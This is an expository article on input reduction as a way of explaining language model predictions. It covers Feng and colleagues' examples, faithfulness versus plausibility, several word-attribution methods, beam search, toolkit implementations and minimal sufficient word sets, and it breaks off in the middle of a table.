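# Input reduction as an explanation of language model predictions: faithfulness and stability in reading comprehension, natural language inference and visual question answering

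## What does it mean to explain a prediction by the words that survive deletion?

Input reduction is a procedure for explaining why a language model made a particular prediction. It repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the prediction, stopping when one more deletion would change the prediction. The words left over are the reduced input. The argument for treating them as an explanation is that the model made the same prediction without the other words, so it must have relied on these. Feng, Wallace and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) and found that the reduced input is often one or two words that mean nothing to a person.

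One example uses a short passage about Nikola Tesla. In 1899, John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a new lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his experiments in Colorado Springs. A question-answering model is asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and correctly answers "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction then deletes words from the question until only "did" remains. Given the full passage and this one-word question, the model gives the same answer, and its confidence rises to 0.91.

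Nobody could work out the question from the word "did" alone. Whether "did" still explains the model's answer depends on what we mean by "explain".

### Three tasks, and the part that stays whole

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on three tasks, each with a two-part input. The procedure deletes words from one part and leaves the other, the fixed context, unchanged.

In reading comprehension, the model gets a passage and a question about it. The dataset here is SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has 107,785 question-answer pairs collected from crowd workers reading Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, a stretch of text copied from the passage. For example, one passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The model gets no list of options, so it has to choose among all the spans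 in the passage. Input reduction shortens the question and leaves the passage unchanged. The predicted span must stay exactly the same, so an answer that gained or lost a word would count as a changed prediction.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how two sentences relate. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the SNLI dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs. They showed crowd workers a photo caption (the premise) and asked for three new sentences (hypotheses), one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these examples, in the same order: "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".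 Input reduction keeps the premise fixed and deletes words from the hypothesis, which is only about eight words long on average.

In visual question answering, the fixed context is an image, and the words come from a question about it. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) collected free-form questions such as "What color are her eyes?" and found that about 89% of the answers people gave for real photographs were a single word. Such short answers make it practical to treat the task as a choice from a long list. Feng and colleagues used the model described in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017), which picks from the 3,000 most frequent answers.

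These are the examples that Feng and colleagues put forward, one for each task:

| Task | Fixed context | Before reduction | After reduction | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Passage about Tesla and Astor | What did Tesla spend Astor's money on? | did | Colorado Springs experiments | 0.78 → 0.91 |
| Natural language inference | Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street | Two man is dancing on the street | dancing | contradiction | 0.977 → 0.706 |
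| Visual question answering | Photograph of a flower | What color is the flower? | flower? | yellow | 0.827 → 0.819 |

Some of the three reduced inputs are stranger than others. "flower?" at least names the right object, but it omits that the question was about color. The inference example is arguably stranger than "did". Next to a premise about two people dancing, the hypothesis "dancing" looks true, so a person would lean towards entailment, but the model predicts contradiction.

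The model predicts "Colorado Springs experiments" from the word "did" together with the passage, which stays fixed, and the passage may account for nearly all of the prediction. Feng and colleagues chose paired inputs because nobody can answer a question from one word of it, which makes the mismatch easy to see. They report similar results for sentiment analysis and for quiz questions, where the input has only one part and so no fixed context.

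### Confidence, and a score for every word

All three models are classifiers. A classifier assigns a probability to every label it could give, and the probabilities add up to one. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence in it. (The SQuAD model makes two such choices, one for the word where the answer begins and one for the word where it ends.)

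Kazemi and Elqursh print the top of one such list. For a photograph and the question "What color is the ball?", their model gives 0.33 to "red and white", 0.22 to "red", 0.19 to "white and red", 0.17 to "white" and 0.01 to "red, white". The prediction is "red and white", with a confidence of 0.33. But "red and white", "white and red" and "red, white" are the same answer, and their probabilities add up to 0.53. The confidence of 0.33 partly reflects the list having separate labels for the same answer, so it would be a mistake to read it as the model's chance of being right.

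Input reduction treats a prediction as unchanged as long as the top label stays the same, even if the model's confidence in it falls. In the dancing example, confidence falls from 0.977 to 0.706. With three labels, the top label can have a probability just above one third, and with 3,000 answers, the top answer's probability can be far lower.

The procedure chooses which word to delete by using a word-level attribution method, which scores each input word by its importance to the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts these methods into families. Some delete, mask or replace a word and measure how the output changes. Some use gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. Others fit a simple model that imitates the original model near a single input, average a word's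 contribution over many combinations of the other words, or use the model's attention weights. All of them produce one score per word or word fragment, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap with the high ones in a strong color.

Giving each word a single score has a weakness on tasks with two-part inputs. In Sun's example, a fact-checking claim and the evidence it is checked against both mention "Rodney". The match between the two mentions supports the claim, and a score for either one alone can't express that. Such matches are also common between questions and the passages they ask about.

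Most users of attribution look at the highest-scoring words, while input reduction discards the lowest-scoring ones. If the scores measure importance, as they appear to, both approaches should identify the same words, but Feng and colleagues found that the words left after reduction are frequently not the ones that the usual attribution methods highlight. Some researchers have taken it for granted that the two agree. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019), a paper on classifying the sentiment a sentence expresses about a particular target, uses input reduction as an interpretation tool and says that the words remaining just before the prediction flips "are the most important ones". It adds the sensible condition that the model's confidence has to be meaningful on inputs it has never seen.

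### Faithful and plausible

One could object that "did" makes no sense to people as an explanation, or that it misdescribes how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for the two qualities involved, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

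An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because a sensible-looking heatmap would indicate a correct answer. Yet every heatmap would misdescribe the model. A more realistic case is a text generator that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its output will sound like a person's reasons however the model made its prediction. The danger is clearest in their example of a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model made the prediction.

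An explanation can also be faithful but impossible for people to understand. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, point out that a complete copy of a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but useless to anybody. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a newer case, in which one model describes another's internal state in text accurately enough for a third model to rebuild that state, but the text is in a code that no human can read.

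Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that when large language models explain themselves, a model can give a wrong answer and still faithfully describe the bad reasoning behind it. Such an explanation is what someone looking for the model's errors needs.

So the strangeness of "did" is, so far, evidence only against its plausibility. Lyu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for a sentiment classifier whose explanation consists of function words like "the" and "a". The model may really rely on those words because of some accident in its training data, or it may rely on "awesome" and "great", as it should, and the explanation is wrong. We can't tell which by examining the words more closely.

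Sun stresses that a model's true reasoning can't be observed, so there is no ground truth to compare an explanation with. Researchers use proxies instead, most often keeping or deleting the highlighted words and measuring how the model's confidence changes. Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation is an approximation that loses something. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems the right way to approach reduced inputs too.

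### Enough, necessary, or good evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more to the model. A reduced input can also be read as a claim, but in several ways. If only "did" remains, a reader might conclude that the word is enough for the model to give its answer, that it is necessary for that answer, or that it is good evidence for the answer. Input reduction directly tests only whether the remaining words are enough.

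Input reduction runs the model again after each deletion to check whether the remaining words still produce the same prediction. The final run shows that "did", together with the passage, is enough for this model to answer "Colorado Springs experiments".

The same thing happens in models newer than those of 2018. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, took ordinary English prompts from Wikipedia and removed tokens one at a time for as long as a language model's continuation stayed the same. The removed tokens were typically function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma, but some were content words. One prompt ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and without "the Government for" the model still continued "of which would come from the Treasury". *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that, across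 several large language models, an average of 65% of the characters in few-shot prompts (prompts that include worked examples) could be deleted without changing the content of the output. The figure ranged from 38% to 87% and was highest for the two largest models. Some of this is surely harmless, because a prompt with several worked examples is repetitive and a competent human reader could skip parts of it too. A model's ability to do without most of its input is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a problem.

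Calling a word "important" to a prediction can mean that it is necessary or that it is sufficient. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) separates the two with the sentence "I hate women". For a perfect hate speech detector, "women" is close to necessary, because the sentence is no longer hate speech if the word is changed to "oranges". But "women" is far from sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

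A word can also be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, and this is the case that matters for input reduction. Suppose a model predicts "yellow" for the photograph of the flower whenever the question contains either "color" or "flower". Reduction will delete one of these words and keep the other. The remaining word is sufficient, but it isn't necessary, because deleting it from the full question would not have changed the prediction. Reduction does stop at a point where one more deletion would change the prediction, but by then the question has lost most of its words, and the same deletion may not change the prediction for the question the user asked.

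Whether a reduced input is good evidence is a separate question, because it depends on the world and not just the model. Take a hate speech detector that flags any sentence mentioning women. For that detector, "I hate women" could shrink to "women". The reduced input would be enough for the model and a fair account of how it works, but terrible evidence that someone had written something hateful. Balkır and colleagues cite findings that real detectors learn such correlations between the names of groups and the hateful label. An auditor would want to see this bad evidence. Judging evidence takes people, or at least a standard from outside the model, which is why Feng and colleagues also showed reduced inputs to crowd workers.

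Reducing the question to "did" may have exposed a flaw in the model, but the test shows only that the full question and "did" get the same answer. "Did" explains the original answer only if the model reached both answers in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg list roughly this assumption among those that researchers rely on without stating, namely that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. They don't endorse it, and "did" is hardly similar to the full question. Balkır and colleagues warn that deleting words tends to produce text unlike anything the model would normally receive, so its behavior may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the missing words. The crowd workers behind SQuAD wrote whole questions, and the model could be processing a one-word question in a way that it doesn't process a whole one.

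## How does input reduction score words and remove them?

Input reduction shortens a whole question to the single word "did" by deleting one word at a time, using a word-level attribution method to choose each word. Different methods can lead to different deletions, so the same question and model can yield different reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues used a fast approximation of leave-one-out importance, the simplest of these methods.

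### Leave-one-out importance

Leave-one-out importance is the fall in the model's confidence when one word is missing. Suppose the input x consists of n words, x₁ to xₙ. Let y be the label that the model predicts for x, and let f(y | x) be its confidence in that label. If x₋ᵢ stands for the input without its i-th word, the importance of that word is

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

A positive score means that the model is less confident in y without the word, and a negative score means that it is more confident. The label y is always the original prediction, even if the model would predict something else for the shortened input.

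The SQuAD model computes separate probabilities for the start and end of an answer and picks the span with the highest product of the two. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) applied input reduction to newer models and defined confidence slightly differently. They added the model's raw start and end scores for every span of up to 30 words, then converted all the sums into a single set of probabilities.

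Feng and colleagues credit leave-one-out to earlier work on erasing parts of a model's input. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) scored the words of film reviews by erasing them and measuring the effect on the correct label, whereas Feng and colleagues use the predicted label. Using the correct label makes negative scores useful for finding errors, because they mark words whose removal helps the model. For example, the model did better on a very positive review when "bonehead" was removed from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The predicted label is better for explaining a prediction, because a user wants to know why the model gave its answer, right or wrong.

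Li and colleagues also measured the relative change in log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) rather than the change in probability. This magnifies differences near certainty, which is how "masterpiece" could get an importance of 104 in one of their models. But for a given input and label, both scales rank the words the same way, and input reduction uses only the ranking.

The drawback of leave-one-out is that scoring n words takes n forward passes (runs of the model), each with a different word missing. If the scores are recomputed after every deletion, cutting a ten-word question to one word takes 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 passes.

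### The gradient estimate

A neural network receives each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. With all the other words held constant, the model's confidence f is a function of the i-th word's embedding, eᵢ. The gradient ∇ᵢf is a list that gives, for each number in eᵢ, the rate at which f changes as that number changes.

If the embedding changes by a small amount d, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new confidence by following the slopes in a straight line:

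f(eᵢ + d) ≈ f(eᵢ) + d · ∇ᵢf

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. To blank out the word, set its embedding to zero, which means choosing d = −eᵢ. Then

f(0) ≈ f(eᵢ) − eᵢ · ∇ᵢf

and therefore

f(eᵢ) − f(0) ≈ eᵢ · ∇ᵢf

The left side is the drop in confidence when the word's embedding is set to zero, which is close to leave-one-out importance. The right side is the dot product of the word's embedding with its gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the words together, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to score every word in the input.

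Feng and colleagues used this estimate in all their experiments and report that it "selects the same words for removal as an exhaustive search". This may not be true for other models, because the derivation makes two approximations.

One source of error is that the gradient estimate treats the model's output as a straight line. This first-order Taylor approximation is accurate for small changes, but blanking out a whole word may not be a small change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a one-variable example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so the gradient estimate is 2 × 0 = 0. But setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true importance is 1.

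Confident classifiers are prone to this flattening, since a probability close to one has little room to rise. If it happens only in the last step of a model with two labels, it shrinks every word's score by the same factor and doesn't change their order. Flattening deeper in the network can hide the importance of some words but not others. Li and colleagues made a related criticism, that gradient scores rest on an "overly strong assumption" that the model's decision is a linear combination of its inputs.

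The other approximation is treating a blanked word as a deleted one. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", setting the embedding of "Broncos" to zero leaves an empty position between "the" and "practice". Deleting the word produces "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", in which "practice" looks like a noun. The gradient estimate doesn't account for words becoming adjacent.

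Input reduction can tolerate some inaccurate scores because it runs the model again after every deletion. Inaccurate scores may cause it to remove words in a poor order or stop early, but the reduced input will still give the original prediction. A heatmap made from the same scores isn't checked against the model in this way.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. Their method measures slopes all the way along a path that starts at an uninformative baseline input and ends at the real input. For text, they suggest a baseline in which every embedding is zero. If F is the model's output, x the input and x′ the baseline, the score for the i-th number in the input is

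IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is the distance xᵢ moves. In the ReLU example, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½, and 2 × ½ = 1, the true change in the output.

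In text, xᵢ is one of the many numbers in a word's embedding, and adding up the scores for those numbers gives a score for the word. The word scores then have a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If the model's confidence is 0.90 for the real input and 0.10 for the baseline, the word scores add up to 0.80. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 calls to the model are enough. This is slower than computing a single gradient, but the number of calls doesn't depend on the number of words.

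Completeness requires the word scores to add up to a fixed total, but it doesn't determine how that total is divided among the words. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that other paths from the baseline to the input also give scores that add up correctly, and that the scores for individual words can differ from path to path. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of conditions that do single out the method. A user still has to accept one of those sets as a definition of importance, since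 the mathematics can't establish that definition.

For a two-part input, researchers must also decide what the baseline should contain. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used an empty question as the baseline but kept the accompanying image, table or passage. Their scores therefore divide up, word by word, what the question adds to the fixed context. For visual questions, they excluded all cases where the model gave the same answer to the original and empty questions, because the scores are then uninformative.

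Those are the cases in which input reduction can, in principle, delete the entire question. They aren't rare in reading comprehension either. When Longpre and colleagues allowed reduction to remove every word, 40% of their reduced SQuAD questions ended up empty.

### LIME

LIME (short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) doesn't use gradients at all. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced it as a way to explain any classifier by fitting a simpler model that imitates it near one input. For a sentence, LIME makes many copies with different words missing, runs the classifier on each copy and records its confidence. It then fits a linear model to the results:

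confidence ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if a copy contains the i-th word and 0 if it doesn't, and the coefficient wᵢ is that word's score. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes the linear model as sparse, so many words get a coefficient of zero, and says that the random choice of copies adds uncertainty to the explanation. Lecture slides from UT Austin add that someone has to decide how to perturb the text and what kind of simple model to fit, that running the model on all the copies takes a lot of computation, and that a linear model may poorly describe words that interact.

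### Four ideas of importance

These four methods can disagree even when each works as intended, because they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one word while keeping all the others. The gradient estimate extrapolates from the model's response to a tiny change in the word's embedding. Integrated gradients assign the word a share of the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input. LIME estimates the word's average effect across many copies of the sentence with random words removed.

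Two toy models with two inputs each show how much scores from different methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the first, F = min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Both inputs are needed, because the output is 1 and falls to 0 if either input is set to zero. In the second, F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), either input is enough to give an output of 1. The table lists the scores for x₁ and x₂. LIME is fitted to all four combinations of present and absent inputs, weighted equally, without enforcing sparsity.

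| Method | Both inputs needed | Either input enough |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient estimate | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| LIME | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

LIME gives identical scores to two opposite situations. Leave-one-out separates them, but its scores of zero in the second column could suggest that neither input matters, even though removing both would make the output 0. Integrated gradients give all the credit in the first column to x₁, the smaller input, because it alone determines the minimum along the whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with a method from economics that splits the credit equally, and they call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". That seems right, so two heatmaps can disagree without either being wrong.

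The second column matches the flower question, where either "color" or "flower" alone was enough. Each word's leave-one-out importance is zero until the other word is removed, and then it rises to its full value.

### The reduction loop

The basic procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its prediction, y.
2. Score each remaining word for its importance to y.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
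4. Run the model on the shortened input.
5. If the prediction is still y, return to step 2.
6. If the prediction has changed, put the last word back and stop. The words that remain are the reduced input.

The lowest score can be negative, so the loop starts with any words that were lowering the model's confidence. With exact leave-one-out scores, each step deletes the word whose removal leaves confidence in y highest. The procedure therefore favors high confidence in reduced inputs, which makes the rise from 0.78 to 0.91 in the Tesla example less surprising. The model is still highly confident in an answer to "did".

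The loop is also greedy, meaning it deletes the word that seems least important at each step and never restores it. A ten-word question has 1,023 non-empty selections of words, but the loop follows only one sequence of deletions. Deleting a slightly more important word early might have allowed more deletions later.

Feng and colleagues wanted the shortest reduced inputs they could find, so they added beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions of the input in parallel. At each step they allowed the deletion of any of the k least important words instead of only the lowest one. The number k is the beam size, and it shrinks as the input gets shorter. For an input that currently has L words, the rule is

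beam size = max(1, min(k, L − 3))

They set k to 5, after finding that larger values gave comparable results. With k = 5, the rule gives:

- L = 9: max(1, min(5, 6)) = 5
- L = 5: max(1, min(5, 2)) = 2
- L = 4: max(1, min(5, 1)) = 1

The beam has its full size while at least eight words remain. Once four or fewer remain, the procedure is the same as the basic loop. If the beam did not shrink, a beam of five could delete any word in a five-word question, including the most important one.

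Beam search often finds several reduced inputs of the same minimum length, so a prediction may not have a single reduced input. Work on sufficient input subsets addresses this by looking for several separate sets of words that are each enough to support the prediction. Feng and colleagues also note that the shortest reduced inputs are potentially the most meaningless. Using beam search to find them is a sensible way to stress-test a model, but it may make the results look stranger than those of a greedy search.

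### Where did the Broncos practice?

Feng and colleagues published one complete reduction path for a SQuAD question. In the passage, two teams are preparing for a Super Bowl. The Panthers used the practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The question is where the Broncos practiced, and the model answers "Stanford University" at every step.

| Question at this step | Confidence in start | Confidence in end | Next word deleted | Can a person answer? |
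|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos | Yes |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the | **No, from here on** |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for | No |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl | No |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the | No |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where | No |
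| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | No |

The first deletion makes the question unanswerable. Without "Broncos", a person can't tell which team the question is about, and the passage gives a practice location for each. The words "where" and "practice" still narrow the answer down to two places. A careful reader would have no reason to choose one over the other, but the model's prediction still clearly favors one.

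If the model's confidence in its answer is the product of the two probabilities, deleting "Broncos" raises it from 0.80 to 0.81, so the word's leave-one-out importance is about −0.01. A heatmap of the full question wouldn't highlight "Broncos", and Feng and colleagues argue that this reflects a flaw in the model, not the method. The score accurately measures what happens when the word is removed. In this case leave-one-out would have exposed the flaw without further reduction. They add that in other cases the flaw appears only after a few deletions, so a single round of scores on the full question would miss it.

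The last deletion, which removes "Where", cuts the product from 0.84 to 0.20, but the answer stays the same because no other span scores higher. A drop that large is odd for a word selected as unimportant. Deleting any other word may have lowered the product even more, or the gradient may have been a poor guide by that point. A rule that also required confidence of, for example, at least 0.5 would have stopped at "Where did practice Super?", which is just as unanswerable but still contains the question word. So the part of the finding that doesn't depend on the stopping rule is the first row of the table, where removing the team's name leaves the model just as confident.

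### Choices that change the result

Published versions of input reduction differ in ways that affect which words remain. These versions include the procedures of Feng and colleagues and of Longpre and colleagues, as well as implementations in two open-source toolkits. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) includes input reduction among several methods for explaining and attacking language models. TextAttack, a library of attacks on language models, offers it as one of its recipes.

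| Version | How it scores words | When it scores them | Beam size | Words it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Gradient estimate | At every step | 5 | None in the part being reduced |
| Longpre and colleagues | Exact leave-one-out | At every step | 3 | None in the question |
| AllenNLP Interpret | Smallest gradient value | At every step | 3 by default | Any the user lists |
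| TextAttack | Exact deletion | Once, on the original text | No beam | Stop words |

TextAttack's recipe for input reduction does not delete stop words, which are very common words such as "the". The usual English lists of stop words include "what", "did" and "on". With such a list, the recipe could never reduce "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the best-known example of input reduction, because "What" and "on" would have to stay. The recipe can delete only the content words, which are the ones a person would most want to see in an explanation.

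In reading comprehension, everyone leaves the passage whole. Longpre and colleagues explain that the possible answers are spans of the passage, so deleting words from it would also delete possible answers. If one removed everything except the predicted answer, the model would keep its prediction simply because it had nothing else to choose.

Even two versions of input reduction that both use gradients can delete words in a different order if they score them differently. Feng and colleagues use a dot product, which can be negative, so it separates words that raise the model's confidence from words that lower it. For its heatmaps, AllenNLP Interpret uses the L2 norm of each word's gradient, which is the gradient's length and is never negative. If "smallest gradient value" in its input reduction also refers to this length, the toolkit first deletes the words to which the model is least sensitive,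 while Feng and colleagues first delete the words that most lower the model's confidence. If the L2 norm is used with integrated gradients, the word scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

Another choice is whether to delete a word or mask it, which means replacing it with a neutral placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding words in their original positions. TextAttack's search code can score words by deleting each one or by replacing it with a token for an unknown word, but the input reduction recipe uses deletion. Both methods produce sentences that don't look much like ordinary text, and researchers who measure faithfulness have compared the alternatives in detail.

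Scoring the words only once, as TextAttack does, takes less compute (n passes for the whole ranking), but the ranking goes out of date as words are removed. In the flower example, "color" and "flower" would both be at the bottom of the original ranking. Once one is deleted, the other becomes indispensable, but its rank doesn't change. Rescoring at every step avoids this problem, but it also makes the path harder to predict, since the importance scores can shift sharply after a single deletion.

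Implementations also stop at different points. The basic loop stops as soon as deleting the lowest-scoring word changes the prediction, even though a word with a slightly higher score might still have been removable. Longpre and colleagues continue until deleting any one of the remaining words would change the prediction.

Finally, an implementation must define what counts as "the same prediction". TextAttack checks only the top label, prefers shorter texts and uses confidence to break ties. However, it skips any example where the model's prediction differs from the supplied label, so if the labels are correct, it can't explain the model's mistakes. Feng and colleagues' procedure doesn't have this restriction because it is never given the correct answer.

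Some models make many predictions at once. A named entity recognizer, for instance, tags each name in a sentence as a person, organization or location. Wallace and colleagues reduce the sentence separately for each tag, so one sentence can have several reduced inputs. In their example, "named" was enough for the person tag, "at" for the organization and "in downtown" for the location. The AllenNLP code recognizes such models by looking for an output field called "tags", a check that is brittle according to its documentation.

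Reduction has to stop sooner when the test for an unchanged prediction is stricter. On SQuAD, the model must still select exactly the same answer span, and in visual question answering even a change from "red and white" to "white and red" would end the reduction. Natural language inference has only three labels, so a hypothesis can lose much of its meaning before the predicted label changes. A one-word question that still produces the exact span is therefore more surprising than a one-word hypothesis that keeps its label, and the lengths of reduced inputs aren't directly comparable across tasks.

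## What does a smallest sufficient set of words show?

A set of words is sufficient if the model still makes its original prediction when it gets only those words and any fixed context. Input reduction produces a short input, but in general it doesn't find the smallest sufficient set. It can miss that set in more than one way.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to shorten inputs that crash programs. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes delta debugging, an algorithm that cut 896 lines of HTML that crashed the Mozilla browser to the single line responsible. It also distinguishes three kinds of minimality, which apply directly to words. The last column below gives the number of runs needed to check a five-word set taken from a ten-word question, excluding the empty question.

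| Kind | Meaning | Runs to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1-minimal | Removing any one word makes the set insufficient | 5 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller selection from the set is sufficient | 30 |
| Smallest | No set with fewer words, from anywhere in the question, is sufficient | 385 |

Suppose a sentiment classifier predicts "positive" for "never not good" but not for "not good", "never good" or "never not". The three words are then 1-minimal, since removing any one of them changes the prediction. They aren't subset-minimal, because "good" alone is predicted positive. In "never bad, always great", the pair "never bad" could be subset-minimal, since neither word is sufficient alone, but it isn't the smallest sufficient set because the single word "great" is also sufficient.

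The reduction loop removes words one at a time, so 1-minimality is the most it can guarantee. The basic version may not achieve even that, because it stops at the first failed deletion. Longpre and colleagues' stricter stopping rule does guarantee 1-minimality, as does combining exact leave-one-out scores with a confidence threshold. With the threshold, the lowest-scoring word is the one whose removal leaves confidence highest, so if removing it takes confidence below the threshold, removing any other word would too.

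If confidence were monotone, meaning that adding a word could never lower it, every 1-minimal set found by greedy deletion would also be subset-minimal. Any smaller selection from such a set lies within the words left after deleting just one, and since those words already failed the test, the smaller selection would fail too. *SkillReducer* (2026), which applies delta debugging to the descriptions of AI agents' skills, assumes a monotone test. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that without monotonicity greedy deletion can miss a subset-minimal explanation of a single prediction. Language models clearly violate the assumption, since confidence in the Tesla example rose as words were removed.

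Finding the smallest set is harder still. A computer could easily try all 1,023 selections from a ten-word question, but a 100-word review has about 10³⁰. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks when a fixed placeholder replaces each missing feature, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They also show that, for n features, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero, and that factor can be almost as large as n. These are worst-case results, so a particular question may still be easy.

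Bassan, Huang and Katz found efficient algorithms for a related problem, identifying features that are sufficient on average across a whole dataset. This makes sense for a table of medical records, where the third column always means the same thing, but it is less useful for questions, where the third word changes from one question to the next.

### Searching past the first failure

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, designed a greedy search that avoids some of the weaknesses of input reduction. It looks for sufficient input subsets, which are sets of features that alone keep the model's confidence at or above a chosen threshold τ. The method masks words instead of deleting them. The mask is the average embedding, because an embedding of zeros affected predictions more. The search has four steps:

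1. Mask the word whose loss leaves confidence highest. Repeat with the remaining words until none is left, and record the order.
2. Start from the fully masked input and restore words in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked. Stop as soon as confidence reaches τ. The restored words are a sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original input and repeat the first two steps on the other words.
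4. Stop when the words that remain can't bring confidence up to τ.

Carter and colleagues wanted subsets that contain no smaller sufficient subset, but acknowledge that their procedure achieves this only approximately. They prove that masking any one word in a subset takes confidence below τ, a property called 1-minimality (Proposition 1). Each subset is also the smallest sufficient one that the backward sweep passed through. Unless the subsets cover the entire input, masking all of them together also takes confidence below τ (Proposition 2), so the remaining words can't support the decision on their own.

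The backward sweep continues until it has masked everything because confidence can fall below the threshold and later recover. Carter and colleagues give an example with a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. Stopping at the first failure would have left a large set of pixels with a confidence of 0.700, but continuing the search found a smaller set with a confidence of 0.704. "Never not good" could behave the same way, since masking "never" makes the phrase negative and then masking "not" makes it positive again. Input reduction would stop at the negative prediction, before reaching "good".

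The full sweep takes more computation. For p words and k subsets, the number of model runs grows in proportion to p²k, although a graphics processor can perform many of them at once.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicted how favorably beer reviewers had rated aroma, with a threshold of 0.85. When they instead kept the words ranked highest by integrated gradients, LIME or one-at-a-time masking, the same number as in the sufficient set, those words often failed to reach the threshold. So a heatmap can highlight words that matter individually without highlighting a set that is enough for the prediction. The sentences that a human annotator had marked as describing the aroma often weren't enough for the network either.

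### When either of two words is enough

Repeating the search matters most when the input contains more than one set of words sufficient for the prediction. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 if word A or word B is present and 0.3 if both are missing. With a threshold of 0.7, either word is sufficient on its own.

| Words visible | Confidence | Reaches 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | Yes |
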